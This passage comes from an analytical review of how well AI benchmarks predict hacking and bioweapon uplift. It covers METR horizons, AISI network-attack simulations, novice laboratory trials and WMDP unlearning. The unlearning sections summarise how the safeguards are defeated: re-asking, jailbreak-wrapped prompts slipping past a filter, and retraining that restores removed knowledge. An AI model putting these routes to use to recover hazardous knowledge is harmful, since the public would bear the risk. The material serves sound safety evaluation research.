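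Individual pairs of tests can also show little correlation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge. Some of its correlations are based on as few as five models, and with so few the true value could be almost anything, so this is weak evidence at most.

### When hacking ran ahead of the general index

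For a while, the general index kept pace with hacking ability. Epoch's index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* equates five points with one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon, as a rule of thumb. Together, these figures imply 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon on its own hacking tasks had doubled every 4.7 months. The two doubling times come from different tasks and testers, so their closeness supports using a single number to track hacking ability over that period.

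Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then broke the pattern. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that both scored well above its trend. But Marcus pointed out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Mythos was not far off the trend on Epoch's general index. Marcus meant this as reassurance about AI progress in general, and it is reasonable evidence for that. For anyone responsible for computer security, it is more worrying than reassuring, because someone who watched only the general index would have missed the jump in hacking.

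Two models are little evidence, and AISI doesn't know whether they are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Its suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos completed all six every time, so AISI can tell that Mythos is above the old trend but not by how much.

Hacking could plausibly pull ahead because of how models are trained. A computer can mark answers in programming and mathematics automatically, so developers can train models in these fields by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model whenever it succeeds. Epoch found that progress had accelerated on its general index, its mathematics index and METR's horizon, which all lean towards these fields. It found no acceleration on WeirdML, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, but it had only about a year of earlier data to compare.

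Hacking is also easy to mark, because a break-in either works or doesn't. Growing a virus takes days or weeks, and someone has to be in the laboratory to see whether it worked. Hacking is therefore likely to improve faster than practical help with biology, even if past models improved at both.

It is even harder to detect a specialised model from a correlation. Suppose that general ability and hacking ability have a correlation of 0.9 across 100 past models. A developer then takes a model of average general ability and trains it on hacking until it is two standard deviations above average at that skill alone. Adding this model to the data only lowers the correlation from 0.90 to 0.88. Yet anyone who used its general ability to predict its hacking ability would have guessed average, an error more than four times the typical size. The prediction fails because the correlation describes models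 that developers trained in broadly similar ways, and this model was trained differently.

A general index based on mathematics and general knowledge also barely reflects a model's safeguards. If a developer removed the model's refusals to attack computers, the model would become far more useful to an attacker, but its score would hardly change.

### One skill at different computing budgets

Even a test of hacking alone doesn't yield a single result. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and testers usually limit how many a model may use on each task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* argues that the result should be seen as a curve, because it changes with this token budget. AISI estimated the 80% horizon of the best models on hacking tasks at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task, and 14 hours with 50 million. A government with a capability threshold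 of eight hours would find these models below it on the smaller budget and above it on the larger one.

The number of tokens a model needs for a task grows roughly as the time a person would need, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. At a power of 0.85, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about seven times as many tokens. A low token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these tend to matter most for danger. About 8% of AISI's hacking tasks needed at least 10 million tokens, and no model finished the simulated attack on a company network with fewer than 30 million.

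Newer models also make better use of a large token budget than older ones, so progress looks faster when the budget is larger. Among models from the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. An increase of that size would shorten a doubling time of four months to two and a half.

AISI's low cap makes results comparable over time, and without it the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. But an attacker has no reason to stay under it. On simulated network attacks, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no technical sophistication from the person running the model. So a tester who wants to rule out danger, rather than track a trend, should at least keep raising the budget until the score stops rising, although AISI admits that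 "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

Extra computing helps more on some tests than others. On HealthBench, a healthcare test, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that more computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see whether it succeeds. If so, an index that gave every test the same modest budget would understate hacking ability more than medical knowledge, and could rank the hazards wrongly.

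AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. It cautions that "no single benchmark result should be read as a precise measure of AI capability".

### The dispute over the time horizon

METR's time horizon has become the best-known attempt to put general progress on one scale. In March 2026, METR wrote that the results were becoming more sensitive to analysts' choices as models approached the top of its task suite. Correcting one modelling mistake had just cut the time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, and for older models by less.

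The uncertainty for the best models is much larger than that. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, which is about 3.7 doublings, or 15 months of progress at one doubling every four months. Cotra, who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she doesn't take the 12 hours literally, partly because METR has timed people on so few long tasks. She still thinks time horizons are the most useful way to make benchmark results intuitive. METR's January 2026 revision gives her view some support. It used a larger set of tasks to re-estimate the horizons of 14 models, and most of the new estimates fell within the earlier intervals.

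Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks we can learn almost nothing from the measure, partly because of its tasks. About a third of the tasks in the largest set METR drew on have solutions publicly available online, so models may have memorised them. METR also rated its tasks for "messiness", meaning features of real work such as changing conditions or mistakes with serious consequences. On the messier half, no model in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time. Models have improved a lot since then, but the criticism still applies to the choice of tasks, because breaking into a company that fights back would count as messy.

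His other criticisms concern the people whose times set the scale. METR recruited them mainly through its staff's contacts and had only about three successful attempts per task. It paid them by the hour, which rewards slowness, but also offered bonuses for speed.

These complaints cast more doubt on the length of the horizon than on its growth rate. If hourly pay made everyone take twice as long, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. Memorised solutions could distort the trend more, because newer models may have seen more of them. Anyone setting a capability threshold in hours also needs the length to be right.

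Naam objects that the horizon doesn't match real work. Using AI companies' data on their own research tasks, he finds that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after he adjusts for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools) and about 9 minutes at Google. Projecting from Epoch's index gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long. An expert in a particular field can work much faster than the skilled programmers METR timed, so METR had expected some gap, but only up to about tenfold.

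Naam adds that the gap is growing, which depends a good deal on the success rate one chooses. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. One can place each group at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and draw METR's curve through the two points for each month:

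| Month | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | about 50 minutes | about 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | about 2 hours 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

On this rough estimate, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's pace, while the 80% horizon barely changed. The 80% figures are less certain because they extrapolate far below the two-hour mark where the data begin. iXBT notes that OpenAI also warns that staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. But the data suggest that METR and Naam could both be right, with agents occasionally completing longer tasks while remaining unreliable on short ones.

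Marcus similarly objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and doesn't measure reliability. That objection is fair for METR's software tasks, but it is less reassuring about hacking, because Mythos Preview never failed on AISI's longest tasks.

AI research also involves several skills, and a single success rate would hide differences between them. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

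METR widened its measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results on skills that matter for AI research, along with robustness checks and diagnostics for the time horizon. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

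Earlier that month, METR had raised the same concern about another single number, Anthropic's internal capability index. METR found that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8), but the index might exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

Most benchmarks consist of tasks that a computer can mark, so strong correlations between their scores probably show only that models improve together at that kind of task. Someone planning an attack also has to choose a target, decide whom to trust and notice when a plan is failing, and a model's help with those things is much harder to score.

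## Do scores predict what people and models can do?

Tests can agree and still all miss the same thing. Comparing scores with outcomes closer to harm is a more direct check. Such outcomes include whether people can do laboratory work with a model's help, or whether a model can carry out a whole cyberattack by itself. So far, high scores have predicted what models can do in hacking better than what novices can do in a biology laboratory with a model's help.

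### Better than virologists on paper

AI models' scores on the Virology Capabilities Test are a strong reason for concern about biological risk. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in 2025, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to fit their own fields. o3 did better than 94% of the virologists on the questions they answered. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist.

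The experts' average of 22% is better than it seems because the marking is strict. Each question lists several statements, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* explains that an answer counts only if it includes every correct statement and no incorrect one. Random guessing would succeed about 6% of the time with four statements and 0.1% with ten.

Strict marking also magnifies differences. Suppose every question had six statements, and the person or model judged each one independently. Someone who judged 78% of statements correctly would score about 22%, and someone who judged 87% correctly would score about 43%. So although o3 scored twice as high as the experts, its advantage on any single statement may have been much smaller.

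The answers also represent a consensus among a few virologists. SecureBio concludes that individual experts are worse than expected at identifying that consensus, whereas models are good at it because they have learned from the writings of many specialists. This skill is useful to anyone stuck on an experiment. But the test covers standard methods that researchers use every day, and SecureBio says it "does not measure hazardousness per se".

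An amateur would also need to know enough to ask such questions. SecureBio replies that tutorials and the models themselves can teach an amateur enough to do so. Trials with novices can test this claim.

### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use several leading models with novices who had only the internet. The 57 participants worked on eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. On the virology test, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while experts scored 22.2%.

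Zhang and colleagues report that, across all the tasks, novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. But 4.16 is a ratio of odds. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%. The actual accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is still a large effect, at roughly three and a half times.

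Novices using models usually did worse than a model working alone. On a test of molecular biology, they scored 25.3%, compared with 49.2% for a model by itself. So a model's own score can greatly overstate how much it helps a novice. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many fields. Novices with models beat the best model on it, but a few participants had found some of the questions online, so this result is less trustworthy.

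Models gave no measurable benefit on one long virology task, where participants scored 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, which they suspect removed the need to search for it. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so it is hard to draw firm conclusions from this task.

The virology figures come from only ten people, none with a scientific background, who each answered many questions. The other 47 participants did the programming tasks. Everyone also knew whether they had a model. These weaknesses probably don't explain a fivefold difference in virology scores. The greater limitation is that the outcome was itself a test score, so the trial showed that novices can get expert-level answers from models, but not that they can use those answers in a laboratory.

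### Novices in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to do laboratory work with either the internet alone or the internet and leading models. The participants worked four hours a day for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no instruction in the tasks.

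The five tasks represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Of the 77 people with models, 4 completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 people without (6.6%). Hong and colleagues had chosen the models, including o3, for their high scores on biology tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test. Models that had done well against virologists on a written test therefore made no visible difference to how many novices completed the core tasks.

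Models appeared to help more on some individual tasks. In cell growing, 68.8% of participants succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among those who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference, but excluding dropouts can bias a comparison. Participants with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. Of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across four of the tasks, 21 were reached by more participants with models than without.

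Models helped much less with assembling DNA. They often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and novices had trouble noticing the errors. Participants with models first requested materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells.

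The novices may not have used the models well. Four in ten never uploaded an image, although most of the virology test's questions include one. But novices who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so using them more might not have helped by itself. Refusals probably weren't the main obstacle, because the models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests.

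### How much the null result rules out

Only nine of the 153 participants finished the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

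Hong and colleagues planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of novices would succeed without models and 40.4% with them. Experts and experienced forecasters expected 12% and 27%. Both predictions mean that models would roughly double the success rate. The trial can't rule out a doubling, and by the researchers' own calculation it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. But novices found making a virus much harder than predicted, both with and without a model. Only 5.2% succeeded with one, far below the 27% that experts and forecasters expected.

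Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI models makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability of some benefit. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and it assumes that other tasks resemble these five. Even so, 1.4 is probably the trial's most useful number if it is quoted with its interval.

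Whether a factor of 1.4 is reassuring depends on how many people would succeed without a model. If only one attempt in a million would, the model adds very little danger, but if many capable people were already trying, 40% more successes could be a disaster.

The trial's conditions were easier than an attacker's in some ways and harder in others. Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment and materials, simplified some of the work and didn't ask anyone to join the steps into one project. But they also banned homework and outside help, and stopped after eight weeks, while a determined attacker might keep going for years. We also can't learn much from the trial about trained biologists, who could spot a wrong sequence and ask better questions.

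The models in this trial are now old. Most participants did their work before GPT-5 became available in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, reports that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus. More accurate guidance could help with the kind of task where the older models gave wrong sequences. But a novice may not be able to follow it, and there appears to be no published laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models.

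Robots could also do some of the work that novices found hard. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests biology tasks that require programming, and leading models matched or exceeded experts on it. The researchers checked one result in a laboratory, where a model from OpenAI's o4-mini series wrote instructions that a robot used to assemble DNA. A trial of people working by hand may therefore miss part of what a model makes possible, although one success doesn't show that a robot could replace a skilled worker.

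### Expert advice without better plans

Planning falls between answering questions and doing laboratory work. Two early studies found no significant improvement in people's plans for biological attacks when they could use an AI model. OpenAI gave GPT-4 to some of its 100 participants, and the research organisation RAND used models from 2023. RAND had only 15 teams, so its study was unlikely to detect anything but a large effect.

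*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger study, in which 527 people with limited scientific training wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group used only public tools, and another had an unnamed pre-release model from the start. A third group wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group wrote them.

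Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and equaled at least 10% of the grading scale. Only the radiological plans met this standard. The rule was strict, so the result for biology doesn't mean the model gave no help.

The experts also judged the quality of the model's instruction, but their ratings were a poor guide to uplift. They rated the instruction expert-level or better in 69% of the chemical cases and 68% of the radiological ones, yet the model materially improved only the radiological plans. A test of the model's answers would have made the two hazards look equally worrying. Expert advice may have added little to the chemical plans because people could already find much of what they needed. Nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are only experts' estimates of what would work.

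To find out whether a higher score means more uplift, researchers would need to give different people models with different scores. Most of the trials above let participants mix several models or tested only one. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a trial closer to this design, in which 20 novices worked on paper with models from 2026. The result was much lower for Beam (0.4) than for Kimi K3, another open model (6.6). Beam also scores lower on the molecular biology test (48.5% against 59.3%), so the trial and the test rank the two models in the same order. But two models and 20 people are very little evidence, and comparing the models doesn't show how much either adds to an internet search.

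### Weak evidence and a reasonable precaution

Developers had to decide what to do about high biology scores before results from any of the large trials were available. Ho and Berg reviewed biological testing at eight developers in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Epoch AI, June 2025). Question-and-answer benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg found no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had run any biological tests.

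They consider the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative than WMDP, whose questions often resemble a science quiz. Part of LAB-Bench, a set of tests for AI research assistants, asks models to find errors deliberately added to published protocols. They criticise this part because an attacker could look up the correct version.

Developers published too little about most of their other tests for outsiders to judge them. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic measured how much better people did at planning to acquire a biological weapon when they had the model. People with only the internet scored 25%, and the threshold for significant additional risk was a fivefold improvement. That would require a score of 125%, which is impossible if the scale stops at 100%, and Anthropic hadn't said where it stops. Ho and Berg accept that disclosing some details might help attackers, but disclosing the scale's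 range probably wouldn't.

Sceptics of the danger argue that written tests don't measure hands-on skill or access to a laboratory. Ho and Berg think both objections have some merit. But virologists don't seem to regard hands-on skill as much more important than other obstacles, and many people already have access to laboratories. Ho and Berg think settling the matter would require at least physical trials, which could still mislead if the tasks were too easy or participants had too little time.

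They conclude that the tests do not provide strong evidence that models can enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating stricter protections for Claude Opus 4, because the danger was plausible and the tests couldn't rule it out. These conclusions are compatible because precautions can be worth taking even when a catastrophe is unlikely. If a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as taking the precautions, and the precautions would prevent it, they are worth taking whenever its probability is above 0.1%. The probability can be above that level even when the evidence is too weak to show that a model is dangerous.

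Hong and colleagues later included Claude Opus 4 in their laboratory trial. Their result makes it less likely that the model helped novices a lot. But it came nine months after the model's release and still allows for more than a doubling of success, so it doesn't show that the precaution was a mistake. Once the tests are saturated, however, "we can't rule it out" will apply to nearly every new model, and developers won't be able to use this reasoning to decide which models need the most protection.

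### From single tasks to a whole attack

In hacking, testers can compare a model's scores on single tasks with its success at a whole attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. A separate suite also tests single tasks, the longest of which takes an expert 12 hours. Mythos Preview had a perfect record on the six longest, and GPT-5.5 nearly matched it, completing five every time on a small computing budget and the sixth every time without a limit.

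Both models did worse on AISI's 32-step simulated network attack than on the single tasks, even with up to 40 times as many tokens. GPT-5.5 and the April 2026 version of Mythos Preview each finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that a model must combine different kinds of work, such as exploring the network, stealing passwords and moving between machines, before it can extract data from a protected database.

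The length of the chain may explain much of the difference. If each of the 32 steps had the same independent chance of success, a model with a 96.3% chance per step would finish 30% of its attempts, and one with a 98.4% chance would finish 60%. A suite of single tasks can hardly distinguish those two models. Real steps vary in difficulty, so this is only a rough guide. In the seven attempts it didn't finish, Mythos Preview still completed about 18 steps on average.

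A later version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, a lead this large would occur almost one time in five even if the two versions were equally good. But the later version also completed "Cooling Tower", AISI's simulated attack on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before, so the improvement is probably real. The earlier version got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching the industrial equipment, so its failure showed little about whether it could attack industrial systems.

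In one case, at least, models with similar scores had similar outcomes. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 equals Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, and GPT-5.5 finished the network attack as often as the April version did. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months* reports that two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, nearly complete the full simulation, so scores on this test are also close to the maximum.

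### What an undefended network leaves out

AISI's simulated networks have no defenders watching for intruders and few tools for stopping them. The model starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to get, and the weaknesses it needs are there by design. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company networks, but can't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. In the spring AISI planned to add active defences, but its simulations still lacked them in July.

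The simulations don't penalise a model for setting off alarms either, which matters most when an attacker can try repeatedly. If a model has a 30% chance of taking over the network each time, five independent attempts give it an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. These attempts would also be cheap, since The Decoder puts the cost of a full-length one at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open and less capable model. In a defended company, the first failed attempt might alert someone who then blocks the others. The attacker could still move on to a different company, so the simulations are a better guide to the danger facing many poorly protected organisations than to the danger facing one well-protected target.

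Evidence from real systems has different problems. The evaluation firm Irregular points out in *FrontierCyber* that finding a flaw in software isn't the same as completing an attack, because the faulty code may not be running or an attacker may have no way to reach it. Discoveries in real software also depend on luck and on the people directing the model, which makes it hard to compare models fairly. Irregular tries to address these problems by testing models on real systems under controlled conditions.

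AISI tried models for two weeks on a test copy of its own defended research platform. Staff directing the models found and fixed several faults, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. This shows that models can help find weaknesses in a real system, but the staff were skilled and had every reason to cooperate. Models have also broken into real organisations' systems during tests, so the lack of defenders in AISI's simulations is no reason to dismiss its results.

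### Why the gap is wider in biology

In hacking, models scored almost perfectly on single tasks but finished a long attack only 30% to 60% of the time, a gap that newer models have almost closed. No one has yet reliably measured the remaining gap, between attacking an undefended simulation and attacking a defended network. In biology, models raised novices' virology scores more than fivefold but had no clear effect on how many completed the laboratory work. Even the later estimate, a 1.4-fold gain per task, is far smaller than the gain in test scores. These numbers aren't on a common scale, but the difference is too large to ignore.

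One reason is that the model types commands in both a hacking test and a real attack, and it can see at once whether a command worked. In the laboratory, a person has to carry out the model's advice, and may misunderstand it, miss an error or lack the necessary skill. Each new attempt also takes time and materials. People without expertise fail to use some of the model's ability even on a computer, as Zhang and colleagues found, and they use even less of it in physical work.

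The two fields also differ in what researchers can safely test. AISI can let a model attack a copy of a network from start to finish, but no responsible researcher could let novices try to make a real biological weapon. The laboratory trial therefore stopped well short of making a weapon, and it had too few successes to measure precisely even what it did test. Some of the apparent gap in biology may result from a lack of data.

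New models can close the gap in hacking just by becoming more reliable over long tasks. In biology, better advice would also help, but people would still need materials, practice and time. That could change quickly if laboratories use robots for more of the physical work, because a model could then act on its own advice and see the results, as it already does when it hacks.

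## Experiments that push a danger score down

WMDP is also a benchmark for unlearning, so since 2024 researchers have tried many ways to lower models' scores on it, mostly using small open models that they can alter and retrain. These experiments show what can happen when people deliberately minimise a danger score. Researchers have found it fairly easy to get a low score, but much harder to show that the hazardous knowledge is gone.

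### How unlearning works

The surest way to remove knowledge would be to train the model again from scratch without the hazardous texts, which is expensive. Unlearning methods adjust the finished model instead. Researchers choose a forget set, such as papers on dangerous biology, and a retain set, such as Wikipedia articles. According to Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, a common approach is to minimise a sum of two losses:

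$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{retain}}$$

The forget loss falls as the model gets worse at the hazardous material, and the retain loss rises if it gets worse at everything else. The weight λ sets the priority given to preserving other knowledge.

Methods differ mainly in the forget loss. Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse, so the model gets worse at predicting the hazardous texts. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a more stable version of this. RMU, which Li and colleagues published with WMDP, scrambles the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) when it processes hazardous text. Other methods train the model to answer "I don't know".

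Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, describe the ideal result as a WMDP score of about 25%, the score expected from guessing, with almost no change on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Researchers need the MMLU score because ruining a model also lowers its WMDP score. When Wang and colleagues applied gradient ascent to Zephyr-7B, its average on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions fell from 54.5% to 24.5%, but its MMLU score also fell, from 60.8% to 24.3%. The low WMDP score was therefore no evidence of selective forgetting, because the model had lost its ability to answer exam questions in general.

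### A fall from 43.10 to 26.47

The method in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) came close to the ideal. It reduced Zephyr-7B's score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 43.10% to 26.47%, while the model's MMLU score fell from 58.90% to 58.05%. If the model guesses among the four options whenever it doesn't know the answer, the share of cybersecurity answers it knew fell from about 24% to about 2%. By the same calculation, the share of MMLU answers it knew fell by about one percentage point. RMU did slightly worse on both tests, leaving the model with 28.20% on the cybersecurity questions and 57.50% on MMLU.

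These four numbers show that the modified system does little better than guessing on these questions and still does well on others. They don't show that the knowledge is gone, and in this case it isn't, because the method leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The method sorts the hazardous texts into topics and stores the typical activations for each. When a user's question resembles one of the topics, it steers the model's activations away from that topic. The model processes other questions as usual. Turani and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who has the model's weights, or who removes the stored activations, gets the original model back. They intend the method for companies that run a model on their own servers, where users can't get the weights or remove the stored activations.

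Such a system also works only if it recognises the question. Turani and colleagues took questions from a different benchmark, about fictional authors, and wrapped them in standard jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into answering. The share of questions that triggered the method fell from 86% to 74%, so about a quarter went to the unmodified model. The four numbers don't measure this weakness because they come from questions in their standard form.

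A model can also lose harmless knowledge in neighbouring fields while its overall MMLU score stays stable. Wang and colleagues tested Zephyr on MMLU topics close to biosecurity and cybersecurity, and found that RMU cut its score from 60.8% to 42.4%. That loss is much larger than the one RMU caused on MMLU as a whole, but the two results come from different runs of the method, so the choice of topics may not explain the whole difference.

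Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, found a similar pattern with Llama-3.1-8B. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting a text. RMU raised perplexity roughly 10,000-fold on hazardous text and roughly 100-fold on harmless text from the same fields, but didn't change it on Wikipedia text. A medical student using the model might notice this damage long before a general test revealed it.

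### Asking again

The simplest check is to ask the model to think again. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, put WMDP's biology questions to unlearned versions of two models, then asked them to reconsider without telling them whether they had been right. The NPO rows below are for a version with extra training on the retain set:

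| Model and method | First answer | After reconsidering | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, unmodified | 66.9% | 65.5% | 57.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, gradient ascent | 25.0% | 41.5% | 24.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, NPO | 25.4% | 52.8% | 30.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 26.9% | 26.8% | 55.2% |
| Zephyr-7B, NPO | 25.5% | 36.6% | 23.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 32.1% | 29.2% | 54.3% |

Llama treated with NPO recovered about two thirds of its lost score after only being asked to reconsider. But the models that recovered most had also lost most of their MMLU score, so a researcher applying both parts of the usual standard would already have rejected them. The models treated with RMU kept their MMLU scores and recovered none of their lost score.

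In another check, Pan and Wang told the models when an answer was wrong and removed it from the options. A model with no knowledge would then be right about 33% of the time. The models treated with gradient ascent or NPO were right 51% to 68% of the time, and those treated with RMU 35% to 37%, close to chance.

A model may do this well on a second attempt because unlearning has changed which option it prefers rather than what it knows. If a model always answered A, it would score about 25% whatever it knew, and removing A would reveal its knowledge. Gu and colleagues found evidence of such preferences when they added "I don't know" as a fifth option. Models treated with gradient-ascent methods chose it very often, but they also chose the fifth option when the researchers replaced its text with a remark about the weather in California. When the researchers shuffled the options, two of these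 models chose "I don't know" only about 20% of the time, the rate expected by chance.

RMU's stability is better evidence of forgetting, but it may have another cause. When Pan and Wang told the unmodified Llama that an answer was wrong, it almost always gave a different one. The RMU version did so only 18% of the time, though a model that had simply forgotten the subject should guess again. Pan and Wang suspect that RMU makes the model rigid rather than ignorant. Bringing up the subject it was meant to forget could also disable the model. After a conversation that included WMDP questions, the RMU version of Llama scored 23% on MMLU, which is worse than guessing.

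### Changing the question

Training a model to say "I don't know" often makes it appear to have forgotten things it still knows. Gu and colleagues tested nine unlearning methods on WMDP's biology questions. One method that relies on such training made the model decline many open-ended questions, but the model still answered the multiple-choice versions with high accuracy.

Refusals can also be unstable. Gu and colleagues took a model that had undergone RMU and trained it to say that it didn't know. It declined 63% of questions the first time they asked, but only 26% both times when they asked twice. This shows that a single refusal is poor evidence of what will happen in a longer conversation. It doesn't prove that the knowledge came back, because a model that stops refusing may make something up. A model trained with one version of their own method was more stable, declining 64% of questions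 the first time and 63% both times.

Wording can matter even without a follow-up. *REBEL* (2026) searched automatically for prompts that bring out hidden knowledge, and found that models scoring near 25% on WMDP under ordinary testing were not robust to those prompts.

### Training the knowledge back in

People who download a model can also retrain it. Ataee and Triantafillou list several earlier findings that retraining can undo unlearning. In 2024, for example, Deeb and Roger recovered supposedly unlearned facts by training models on similar facts, and later researchers did the same with harmless data.

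*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tested how much of a lowered score retraining can restore. After NPO, Zephyr scored 26% on WMDP's biology questions. Three passes through a retraining set raised this to 51%, and with more retraining examples it reached 63%, about the same as the unmodified model's score in other studies. With the paper's own method, the score stayed at 26% after three passes. This is encouraging, but three passes are a mild test of a defence that must withstand deliberate attacks.

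*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, a 2026 paper, tried harder to break existing defences. It tested several well-known unlearning methods, only some of which are claimed to resist retraining, and kept the test questions out of the retraining data. With a wide enough range of training settings, none of the methods prevented the knowledge from returning. The result doesn't cover every newer method, but it means a defence should be tested against more than one kind of retraining before anyone relies on it.

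A model's WMDP score doesn't show how well it would resist such retraining. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compared two unlearning methods at points where their WMDP scores were almost identical. After the same retraining, the model from one method regained less of the knowledge than the model from the other, measured on questions left out of the retraining.

One objection to all these experiments is that a model retrained on hazardous biology may have learned the subject afresh instead of recovering what it knew. Keeping the test questions out of the retraining data helps, but related texts could still teach the model related facts. A better comparison would be to give the same training to a model that had never seen the material. If that model learns much more slowly, most of the knowledge that returned in the others must have been there all along.

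### Leaving the material out

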